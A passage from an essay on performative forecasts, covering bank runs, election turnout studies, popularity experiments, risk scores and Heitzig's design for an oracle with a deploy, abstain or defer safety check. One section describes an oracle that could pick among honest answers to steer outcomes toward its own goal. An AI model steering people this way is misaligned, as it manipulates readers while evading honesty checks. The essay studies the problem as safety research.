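Suppose the bank is solvent and its baseline is 0.65, so repeated correction leads to 0.9. An editor who prints 0.9 because her rule requires it makes a run very likely, when she could have made one unlikely without saying anything false. Following a rule does not seem to excuse her.

The least interval, [0.65, 0.9], is no better in this case. If the newspaper prints it and depositors are cautious, a run has probability 0.9, compared with 0.65 if the newspaper prints nothing. The Scaffold's safety check, with the threshold of 1 used earlier, would withhold this answer because it raises the log-odds of a run by 1.58. Heitzig suggests that such a check could use sets too, taking the highest probability of harm in the set to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it, or refer the decision to someone else. Withholding the interval would prevent the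 damage done by publishing it, but a run would still have probability 0.65.

The argument for printing 0.1 assumes the bank is solvent. If it is insolvent, and an early run would force regulators to close it before it lost more money, a low forecast could persuade depositors to leave their money in until the bank has less left to repay them. A Scaffold that counted only a run this month as harm would still choose the low forecast, which would be accurate but leave depositors worse off.

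Repeated choices also increase an oracle's influence. If each of twenty independent questions has two self-consistent answers, the oracle can choose among 1,048,576 combinations of honest answers, each of which leads to a different combination of probabilities. If it chose among them to serve a single goal, it would have great influence without ever publishing a false forecast. This is the strongest reason to worry, as Heitzig does, about an oracle that picks among true answers. It is a weaker reason to worry about a Scaffold that judges each question separately, using a definition of harm that people chose and can inspect.

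When several forecasts would each be accurate if published, a forecaster can choose the one that leads to the best outcome. Whether this counts as advice or steering depends on whether the people affected agree about which outcome is best and know how the forecaster chooses. Nearly all depositors in a solvent bank want it to survive, and a newspaper could announce that it always prints the lowest self-consistent probability of a run, provided it accounted for how depositors would react to that policy. Voters in an election disagree about who should win. If forecasts of 20% and 80% for one candidate would each be accurate if published, no choice between them is neutral. Publishing both forecasts or neither is easier to defend, although either approach may also affect who wins.

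## How people react to a published number or range

A forecaster would have to choose between 20% and 80% for the same candidate only if voters reacted strongly enough to her forecast. A smooth reaction can have several separate fixed points only if its slope exceeds 1 somewhere. In the bank example, the slope reaches about 1.25.

### Election forecasts and turnout

In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested whether people vote less when a forecast makes the result look settled. They recruited 1,171 people from an online panel to play five rounds of a voting game. They gave each player $15 and randomly assigned her to one of two teams. She then saw a forecast of her team's vote share and its chance of winning, both set at random. She could pay $1 to vote for her team, and she gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't.

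Fewer players voted when the stated chance of winning was further from 50%. Turnout fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast was 20 points from 50% (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The researchers found no difference between players whose team was ahead and players whose team was behind.

The stated vote share had no detectable effect. This matters when estimating a reaction function, because a pollster who publishes "55% of the vote" may get a different reaction from one who publishes "an 87% chance of winning", even if both figures come from the same data.

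The players weren't calculating their chance of casting the deciding vote. At these stakes, voting paid only if that chance was above 25%, which is rare except in the smallest groups. In a follow-up with 238 people, the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members, and the size made no difference. In another, with 662 people in groups of 4 to 21, the slope was about twice as steep, at 0.34.

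The game's stakes were only $1, but some field evidence from elections points the same way. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. If the exit polls raised the leader's apparent chance from 50% to nearly 100%, turnout fell by about 0.24 points for each point of increase in that chance. If voters already put the chance at 80%, the slope was about 0.6. But exit polls describe votes already cast, so voters have more reason to believe them than a forecast made weeks earlier. In other field experiments, researchers told people that a race was close. Turnout rose among those reached by telephone, but postcards had no effect, and nobody could check whether people had read them.

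### From turnout to the chance of winning

These slopes describe turnout, but the forecast is the probability that a candidate wins. In a close race, a small change in turnout can change that probability a lot.

Suppose candidates A and B have equally many supporters, and 60% of each side votes when the forecast is even. If a forecast gives A a 30% chance and both sides react as the players did, turnout falls to 56.6% on both sides and the vote shares don't change, so the reaction is flat. But if only A's supporters follow forecasts, A's expected share drops to 48.5%. How much this lowers A's chance of winning depends on how uncertain the result is. In a survey by the same researchers, an expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The table uses that standard deviation and two smaller ones.

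| Standard deviation of A's vote share | A's chance after a forecast of 0.3 | Average slope between 0.3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 points | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 3 points | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 2 points | 0.23 | 1.33 |

With the survey's level of uncertainty, the slope stays below 1 even though only one side reacts. It would be about 0.97 if the true effect on turnout were at the top of the confidence interval. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the slope exceeds 1, and several forecasts can be self-consistent. If A has 50.25% of the supporters, for example, forecasts of about 0.06, 0.38 and 0.52 all are. If only a quarter of A's supporters see the forecast, the slope falls to about 0.35.

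The direction of the effect also changes at 50%. When A is behind, a lower forecast keeps A's supporters at home, which helps make the forecast true. When A is ahead, a higher forecast also keeps them at home, which makes A less likely to win. Westwood and colleagues think something like this may have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because the websites that published probabilistic forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences. Their experiments can't show that it did, because that would require knowing how many of her supporters saw the forecasts and stayed at home as a result.

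People also adopt the number they read only in part. The survey asked 4,151 people about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning put her chance at 69.9% on average. If a forecast of 50% leaves people at 50%, each published point moves their beliefs by just over half a point. The outcome would then have to move nearly 2 points for each point of change in belief for the overall slope to exceed 1. Part of the gap between the published number and people's beliefs came from confusion, since 38% of respondents gave the same number for her vote share and her chance of winning. The turnout slope of 0.17 needs no correction for this gap, because it compares turnout directly with the published number.

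A forecast can also change other forecasts. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. The odds on a betting market rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Westwood and colleagues take this as a sign that traders still paid attention to such forecasts after 2016. But this is a single episode, and traders could have misread the same partial counts independently of the forecast.

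### False popularity

Experiments with popularity counts come closer to showing a self-fulfilling reaction over time. The published count reports what other people have supposedly done, so it isn't a forecast, but people react to it and their choices then change it.

For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts built a website where 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. At one point they inverted the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered.

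*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, describes an earlier experiment with 14,341 participants. Some saw how many times each song had been downloaded, and others didn't. Those who did were split among eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts. Songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict where social influence was stronger, although the best songs rarely did badly.

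The same songs ended up with different levels of success in the music data, but this doesn't prove that there are several fixed points, because a false lead can last a long time even if it is shrinking. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not which of those they then downloaded.

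Consider two songs under that kind of influence. People try each song in proportion to its displayed share of downloads, then download the better song half the time and the worse one 40% of the time. If the better song's displayed share is p, its share of new downloads is

g(p) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.4(1 − p)).

Suppose the website falsely gives the better song a share of 10% and then replaces the displayed share after each round with the share of new downloads. The song rises to 12% in the first round and needs ten rounds to take the lead. The only fixed points are 0 and 1, and the slope near p = 0 is 1.25, so the better song's share moves away from 0 whenever it has any downloads. Someone who stopped the experiment after three rounds would see what looked like a lasting effect of false popularity, although the song's share was already recovering. The recovery would be even slower if the website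 added new downloads to the old total.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can overtake a more popular one. Many people choose the popular option, but if enough others choose the better one, their choices give later people a reason to do the same, until the better option leads. The outcome depends on how many people resist the popular option, so an experiment with one audience is weak evidence about another.

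People may also react differently to false praise and false criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues gave more than 100,000 comments on a website a false up-vote, a false down-vote or neither. Comments with a false up-vote attracted more up-votes, while those with a false down-vote attracted more down-votes but also enough extra up-votes to cancel the effect. A slope measured by raising a number can therefore be wrong when the number is lowered.

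### When an institution reacts

A crowd of voters or listeners usually reacts gradually. A school or hospital can react all at once, when a score crosses a threshold.

School warning systems are meant to defeat their own predictions by identifying at-risk students so that schools can help them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. The effect depends on what schools do with the warning. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave its schools a dropout risk score for each student in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 facts about the student. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state didn't tell schools how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did.

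Perdomo and three colleagues evaluated the Wisconsin system in 2023, using nearly a decade of records. They found that it may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. If extra help begins at a cut-off and adds less than ten percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, some forecast will be within five points of the student's resulting chance. The student described earlier, whose chance jumped by 15 points, would then be unusually hard to forecast.

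Officials can also weaken the reaction to a forecast by ignoring it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because decision-makers who don't share those preferences may disregard the predictions altogether. The same could happen to a Scaffold that chooses the forecast with the least predicted harm, if readers disagree with its definition of harm. Those readers would then be reacting to the Scaffold's reputation as well as to its number, and the forecast it chose might no longer be self-consistent.

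Medical predictions can help prevent the outcome they forecast or help cause it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast models that predict hospital readmission with models that predict death. A high predicted risk of readmission can lead to follow-up care that prevents it. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

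The second case can produce several self-consistent forecasts even if the outcome never rises steeply over a range of forecasts. Suppose a patient would die with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.99 if not, and doctors withdraw treatment when the forecast is 0.9 or higher. A forecast of either 0.7 or 0.99 would then be correct if issued. Thresholds like this seem a more likely source of multiple fixed points than voters' reactions, and they are easier to find because the hospital can look up its own rules.

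### Do people react differently to a range?

Heitzig's simplest result for intervals needs the no-overshoot condition, under which a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual numbers. The cautious depositors satisfy it, because they react to the highest number as if it were the only one. In his worked example, however, Heitzig imagines a founder who is unsettled by a wide answer. If the range has midpoint m and width w, her startup succeeds with probability

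f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where 0.4 is the baseline. The wider the range, the more the outcome moves towards 0.4. If the oracle announces 0.9, the startup succeeds with probability 0.9. If it announces a range from 0.8 to 1, which has the same midpoint, the probability is 0.84.

This founder can violate the no-overshoot condition. Announcing any single number from 0.95 to 1 would give her a chance between 0.933 and 0.95, but announcing the whole range gives her a chance of 0.927. The difference is small, but it means the theorem's simple formula can't be used.

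In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, 1,627 of the people who saw an expected vote share also saw a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points, and 1,649 didn't. Seeing the margin changed neither people's judgments of the race nor how certain they were.

This is only weak evidence against the unsettled founder, because the range was just 4 points wide. In Heitzig's formula, a width of 0.04 would move a probability of 0.9 by only 0.012, which a survey of this size could easily miss. The respondents also saw a central number with the range, and they only gave opinions about an imaginary race. An oracle that announced "somewhere between 10% and 90%" would give its readers no central number to rely on, so we can infer little from this result about how they would react.

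Research on ambiguity gives some support to the cautious depositors. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg asked people to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other held an unknown mixture. Most people prefer the urn with known proportions, whichever colour they are betting on. They act as if the unknown chance of winning were lower than 50%, so they are reacting to a number inside the range. A depositor who treats the chance of a run as close to the top of the published range is reacting the same way to a bad event. This aversion doesn't break the no-overshoot condition, but the founder's loss of confidence can.

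A range might also make people trust the forecaster less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments, with 5,780 participants in all, on how people respond when told that a fact is uncertain. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was described in words instead of numbers. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, which readers can't change. If some readers did distrust a range and ignore it, the event would move towards its baseline. A strongly self-consistent interval allows for that, because it contains the baseline.

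### Deciding with a range

A reader with a single probability can calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the highest. If she has a range, an option may be best at one end and worst at the other, so she needs another rule for choosing.

Suppose a depositor earns $100 if she leaves her money in the bank and there is no run, but loses $400 if there is one. Withdrawing everything costs $50. If she withdraws half, her result is the average of leaving everything in and withdrawing everything. She can also pay $80 for an urgent transfer that is no safer than an ordinary withdrawal. The table shows the expected result of each option in dollars.

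| Option | Run has probability 0.1 | Probability 0.2 | Probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the money | 50 | 0 | −350 |
| Withdraw half | 0 | −25 | −200 |
| Withdraw everything | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Urgent transfer | −80 | −80 | −80 |

If the newspaper prints [0.1, 0.2], she doesn't need a special rule, because leaving the money is best at every probability in the range. If it prints [0.1, 0.9], leaving the money is best below 0.3 and withdrawing everything is best above it.

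The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value over the range is highest. The lowest values are −350, −200, −50 and −80, so she withdraws everything. The rule always gives her an answer unless options tie, but it can be too cautious. If the range were [0.1, 0.32], leaving the money would be worth −60 at worst, so she would still withdraw everything. She would give up a possible advantage of $100 to avoid a possible disadvantage of $10.

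A more permissive rule discards an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. For [0.1, 0.9], it discards the urgent transfer, which is always $30 worse than an ordinary withdrawal. The other three options remain, and the depositor has to choose among them on some basis other than the forecast.

When a forecast is performative, the rule depositors use affects the chance of a run as well as their own decisions. If they all use the worst-case rule, they act as if the probability were 0.9, like the cautious depositors in the earlier examples, and this makes the probability of a run 0.9. If they all use the permissive rule, they might all leave their money in or all withdraw it, so the probability could be low or high. The oracle can't predict the reaction to a range without knowing how readers decide. A depositor who knew how the others decided could work out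 the probability herself and would no longer need the range.

### Deploy, abstain or defer

Heitzig suggests a safety check that uses the highest probability of harm in a set, called the upper probability, to decide whether to deploy an answer, abstain or defer to someone else. He sees this as a way to apply a general preference for caution under uncertainty.

The upper probability alone separates safe cases from the rest, so the check needs something more to decide between abstaining and deferring. One way is to look at the lowest probability too. Suppose the limit for harm is 0.05:

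- If the set is [0.01, 0.03], even the highest estimate is acceptable, and the system deploys the answer.
- If it is [0.08, 0.20], even the lowest estimate is too high, and the system abstains.
- If it is [0.01, 0.20], the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, and the system defers to a person.

A check that used a single estimate of 0.04 in the third case would have allowed the answer without anyone noticing the possibility of 0.20. But wide sets lead to frequent deferrals. For a bank run with a limit of 0.5, the even-handed answer [0.1, 0.9] would always go to a person, while the least answer [0.1, 0.2] would always pass. The person who receives the deferred case must then decide whether to publish the range, replace it with a single number or say nothing. The set was meant to keep this choice away from the oracle, and her decision will affect whether the bank has a run.

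## Estimating reactions to answers that are never given

A person or program deciding what to publish needs to know how people would react to each possible answer. But the newspaper prints only one answer, and the outcome shows only how people reacted to that one. Doctors have the same problem, because they never see how a patient they treated would have done without the treatment.

### A record between 0.2 and 0.4

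Suppose the newspaper has published forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 for thousands of banks like the one in the first section. Runs followed 15.8% of the forecasts of 0.2, 24.6% of those of 0.3 and 35.5% of those of 0.4. The best-fitting straight line is 0.991p − 0.048, and its error between 0.2 and 0.4 is at most 0.008. But the line always gives a run rate about five percentage points below the forecast, so the newspaper would conclude that every forecast is too high. If it kept correcting its forecast by this line, it would end at zero and miss all three fixed points.

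A more flexible curve would not solve the problem. A second reaction function could match the bank's exactly up to 0.4 and then stay at 0.355. Its only fixed point would be 0.1. Both functions would produce the same record, however many banks the newspaper covered.

Even between 0.2 and 0.4, the record may be misleading, because the newspaper based its forecasts on evidence that depositors may also have acted on. Suppose w measures how weak a bank's books look, on a scale from 0 to 1, the newspaper always announces p = w, and runs happen exactly as often as it forecasts. Depositors may be ignoring the newspaper, so that a run has probability w, or they may be ignoring the books and following the newspaper, so that a run has probability p and every forecast fulfils itself. Any weighted average of the two, such as 0.6w + 0.4p, fits the record equally well, because p and w are always equal.

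Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this is a general problem. If a forecaster always gives the same prediction for the same facts, she can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the facts using her data alone.

They also simulated it by adding reactions they programmed to US census data on incomes. They trained a second model to predict each outcome from a person's features and the prediction she had received. With 200,000 cases from a forecaster of this kind, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When they switched to a different forecaster, the second model did worse than a model that ignored predictions.

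### Randomising the announcement

The newspaper can break the link between p and w by adding random noise to its forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that it can then learn how people react to any forecast it had some chance of printing for a given kind of bank. In their simulations, a little noise was enough when data were plentiful.

But noise of up to 0.05 in either direction reveals only the reactions to nearby numbers. To learn how depositors react to 0.9, the newspaper would sometimes have to print 0.9 for a fairly safe bank, which would probably destroy the bank. Similarly, lenders would have to assign interest rates at random to find out how the rates affect repayment, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle to this.

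Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, ask only whether predictions affect outcomes at all. For each case, the forecaster tosses a coin to decide which of two predictions to issue, then compares how often the event follows each one. If the event has probability r after one prediction and s after the other, the number of cases she needs in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

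N = 3.841 × (2(r + s) − (r + s)²) / (2(r − s)²).

For the bank, this gives 38 cases per group to distinguish the reactions to 0.2 and 0.4, and 676 to distinguish those to 0.2 and 0.25. With groups of these sizes, a typical result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Doubling the size of each group would raise the chance of detecting it to about 80%.

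Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no data set made for studying such effects, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. A position on a page isn't a forecast, so this example mainly illustrates how much data is needed to detect a weak effect.

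Finding a fixed point takes more data than detecting an effect. If the newspaper prints 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.476, and the newspaper would need about 1,700 such banks to show that this probability is below 0.5. A negative result in the test for an effect doesn't prove that forecasts have no influence, because the test compares averages. If a high forecast alarmed depositors at half the banks and reassured them at the other half, the two reactions could cancel.

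Randomising across banks also assumes that a forecast for one bank affects only that bank. Depositors who read that one bank is in danger may withdraw from others too. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that in such cases, changing one person's prediction can have a different effect from changing everyone's. Elections are harder still because there is only one winner. A pollster could show different forecasts to different voters and compare their turnout, but she would still have to calculate what would happen if everyone saw the same forecast.

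### Using variation that already exists

Past forecasts sometimes vary in useful ways even when nobody randomised them. Suppose the newspaper rounds its private estimates to the nearest 0.1 before printing them. It prints 0.2 for a bank it estimates at 0.249 and 0.3 for one at 0.251. The two banks are practically identical, so if runs are much more common just above 0.25 than just below it, the printed number is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

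The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 0.25. It would fail if, for example, regulators stepped in at the same figure. Its results also apply only to banks near the cut-off, unless we assume that the separate effects of the facts and the forecast on the outcome add together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the results extend to every bank, but only for numbers the newspaper has printed.

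They also show that a forecast's effect can be estimated when the forecaster is more complicated than the world it predicts. Suppose the newspaper announces p = w², and a run has probability 0.5w + 0.4p. The recorded frequency of runs is then 0.5w + 0.4w². If the direct effect of weak books is known to be linear, the w² term must come from the forecast, so the forecast's effect is 0.4. But if the true formula were 0.5w + 0.2w² + 0.2p, the record would be the same, and the newspaper would overestimate its influence by a factor of two.

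Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing forecasts gradually, because conclusions depend more on assumptions as forecasts move further from past practice. This is sensible advice for a newspaper that has never published a forecast above 0.4, but it makes the fixed point at 0.9 hard to study. The newspaper would first have to publish forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and each increase would make runs more likely at the banks concerned.

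### Modelling the readers

A newspaper that can't observe a reaction can try to work it out from how people make decisions. The depositor in the previous section, for example, does best to withdraw once the probability of a run exceeds 0.3. If the newspaper knew every depositor's threshold, it could calculate how many would withdraw after a forecast of 0.9 without printing that forecast.

The forecaster has to assume that depositors believe the forecast and act on their thresholds, and its record shows only some of these thresholds. Suppose 10% of depositors withdraw after a forecast of 0.2 and 30% after a forecast of 0.4. Three models fit this record but differ on how many would withdraw after a forecast of 0.9. A straight line gives 80%, a bell curve of thresholds gives 91%, and a model in which half the depositors have insurance and never withdraw gives at most 50%.

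Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish statistical error, which comes from having too few observations, from misspecification error, which comes from using a family of models that doesn't include the true one. More forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 would reduce only the statistical error. They also describe a cautious method, in which the forecaster considers a range of plausible reactions and plans for the worst of them. A more direct approach would be to deploy many models and record the reaction to each, but they know of no one who has built a data set this way. Doing so would be expensive, sometimes unethical and often slow, since borrowers may take years to adjust to a new lending model.

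The procedure Perdomo uses doesn't need these estimates because it learns only from the errors of forecasts it has already issued. For the same reason, it can't be used to estimate what would have happened if the newspaper had printed 0.9 instead of 0.1.

### Changing the world and learning from it

A forecaster's influence also makes it harder to learn about the people she forecasts. Rodemann and colleagues consider a job centre that predicts who will stay unemployed and offers training to those at highest risk. If the training works, these people find jobs, and the centre fits its next model to data that the first model's predictions have changed. The new model can do worse on the whole population than on its sample, and the upper bound on this gap rises with the share of people who reacted, as in their traffic example. If that share stays the same, a larger sample doesn't bring the bound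 down to zero.

They illustrate this with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one recorded feature that was different 14 days later. With 95% confidence, the model's average loss on the population is then at most 0.3 higher than on the sample. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this limit, and the 3% whose features changed account for the other 0.29. Giving everyone a 50% chance would produce a loss of 0.69 on the same logarithmic scale.

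The limit describes the worst case, so the real gap may be much smaller. The data also don't establish that predictions caused the changes. Rodemann and colleagues call the exercise an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available. In a partly simulated version, they assigned between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people to training and assumed that the training always led to a job. The limit rose as they assigned more people.

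This trade-off is compatible with the advice to randomise, which involves changing the world in order to learn, because the two concern different facts. A forecaster who influences nobody gets the clearest picture of how people behave without her, but learns nothing about how they react. Rodemann and colleagues find both effects. The model fitted before anyone reacted has the best guarantee, while data from later rounds give a better estimate of how many people react.

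### A network and a separate search

Heitzig proposes to divide the work between a neural network and a search program. The network receives a question and a hypothetical answer, such as the interval [0.1, 0.2], and returns the probability of a run if the newspaper prints that answer. The search program uses these probabilities to test different answers until it finds the least set answer. The newspaper prints that answer, and once the outcome is known, a proper scoring rule scores the probability the network returned for that answer.

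If depositors are cautious and the newspaper prints [0.1, 0.2], the network's best-scoring output is 0.158. Nobody outside sees that number, so it can't affect the event. The network could still steer the search towards a set that makes the outcome easy to predict. Heitzig prevents training from rewarding this by blocking the gradient through the search's choice, as a stop-gradient does.

Heitzig's design doesn't need to score the network on sets, because the search calculates the set from single probabilities. Heitzig cites Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) for the result that set-valued forecasts are hard to elicit with a proper scoring rule. For example, if the newspaper applies the quadratic score to the midpoint of an interval, [0.1, 0.2] and [0, 0.3] always get the same score. If it adds a penalty for width, the forecaster does best to report a single number, and if it adds a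 bonus, she gains by making the interval wider than she believes it should be.

But the outcome tests only the network's estimate for the printed set. To find [0.1, 0.2], the search used the network's estimates of the reactions to 0.2, 0.158, 0.129 and so on as single forecasts, none of which the newspaper printed. The network could be right about every printed set and wrong about all the reactions used to find it. Heitzig lists how to estimate these other reactions as an open question.

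His rule makes the problem worse, because it always gives the same answer to the same question. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the influence of such a forecaster can't be determined from her data without further assumptions. Removing the oracle's choice also removes the variation it could learn from. A random device could restore some variation without giving the oracle any discretion, but the newspaper would then sometimes print a set that the rule didn't select. Random erasures, as in the counterfactual oracle, would at least provide data on the baseline.

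The Scientist AI's Predictor has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues train it on fixed data, so it would have to infer how people react to its answers from data about other forecasts and other readers.

### How a small error changes the answer

Suppose the network overestimates the probability of a run by one percentage point after every forecast. This causes a larger error in the estimated position of the bank's unstable fixed point, which is the boundary between the two basins. The estimate shifts by roughly the original error divided by the slope at that point minus 1, which is 0.01/0.225, or about 0.044. The estimated boundary is therefore 0.557 instead of 0.6.

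For a bank with a baseline of 0.58, repeated correction should lead to 0.1, but it leads to 0.925 when it uses the network's estimates. The table compares a newspaper that prints the limit of the corrections with one that prints the least interval to cautious depositors.

| What the newspaper prints | With the correct reaction | Chance of a run | With the error of 0.01 | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
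| Limit of the corrections | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.915 |
| Least interval | [0.1, 0.58] | 0.575 | [0.58, 0.925] | 0.915 |

The mistake would not show up in the newspaper's record, because the forecast of 0.925 is off by only one percentage point and the interval contains the true probability.

To estimate the reaction to a forecast of 0.6 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the newspaper would need about 9,200 outcomes that followed that forecast. It also has to know the baseline precisely. A thousand erased answers for similar banks would give a margin of error of about three points, so if the estimate were 0.58, the true value could still be above 0.6.

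The two set answers also require different data. For the original bank, with a baseline of 0.2, the least interval depends only on reactions to forecasts between 0.1 and 0.2, just outside the newspaper's record. The even-handed interval depends on reactions to forecasts as high as 0.9, where the newspaper has no data and can't safely collect any. This is a practical reason to prefer the least interval, at least when the baseline is far from a boundary between basins.

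Heitzig's preprint reports no trained system and calculates the reactions in its examples from formulas, so it doesn't test whether a network could estimate reactions well enough. For a first test, researchers could simulate depositors with a known reaction function, train the network only on outcomes of the sets that the search selects, and count how often the network puts a bank in the wrong basin.
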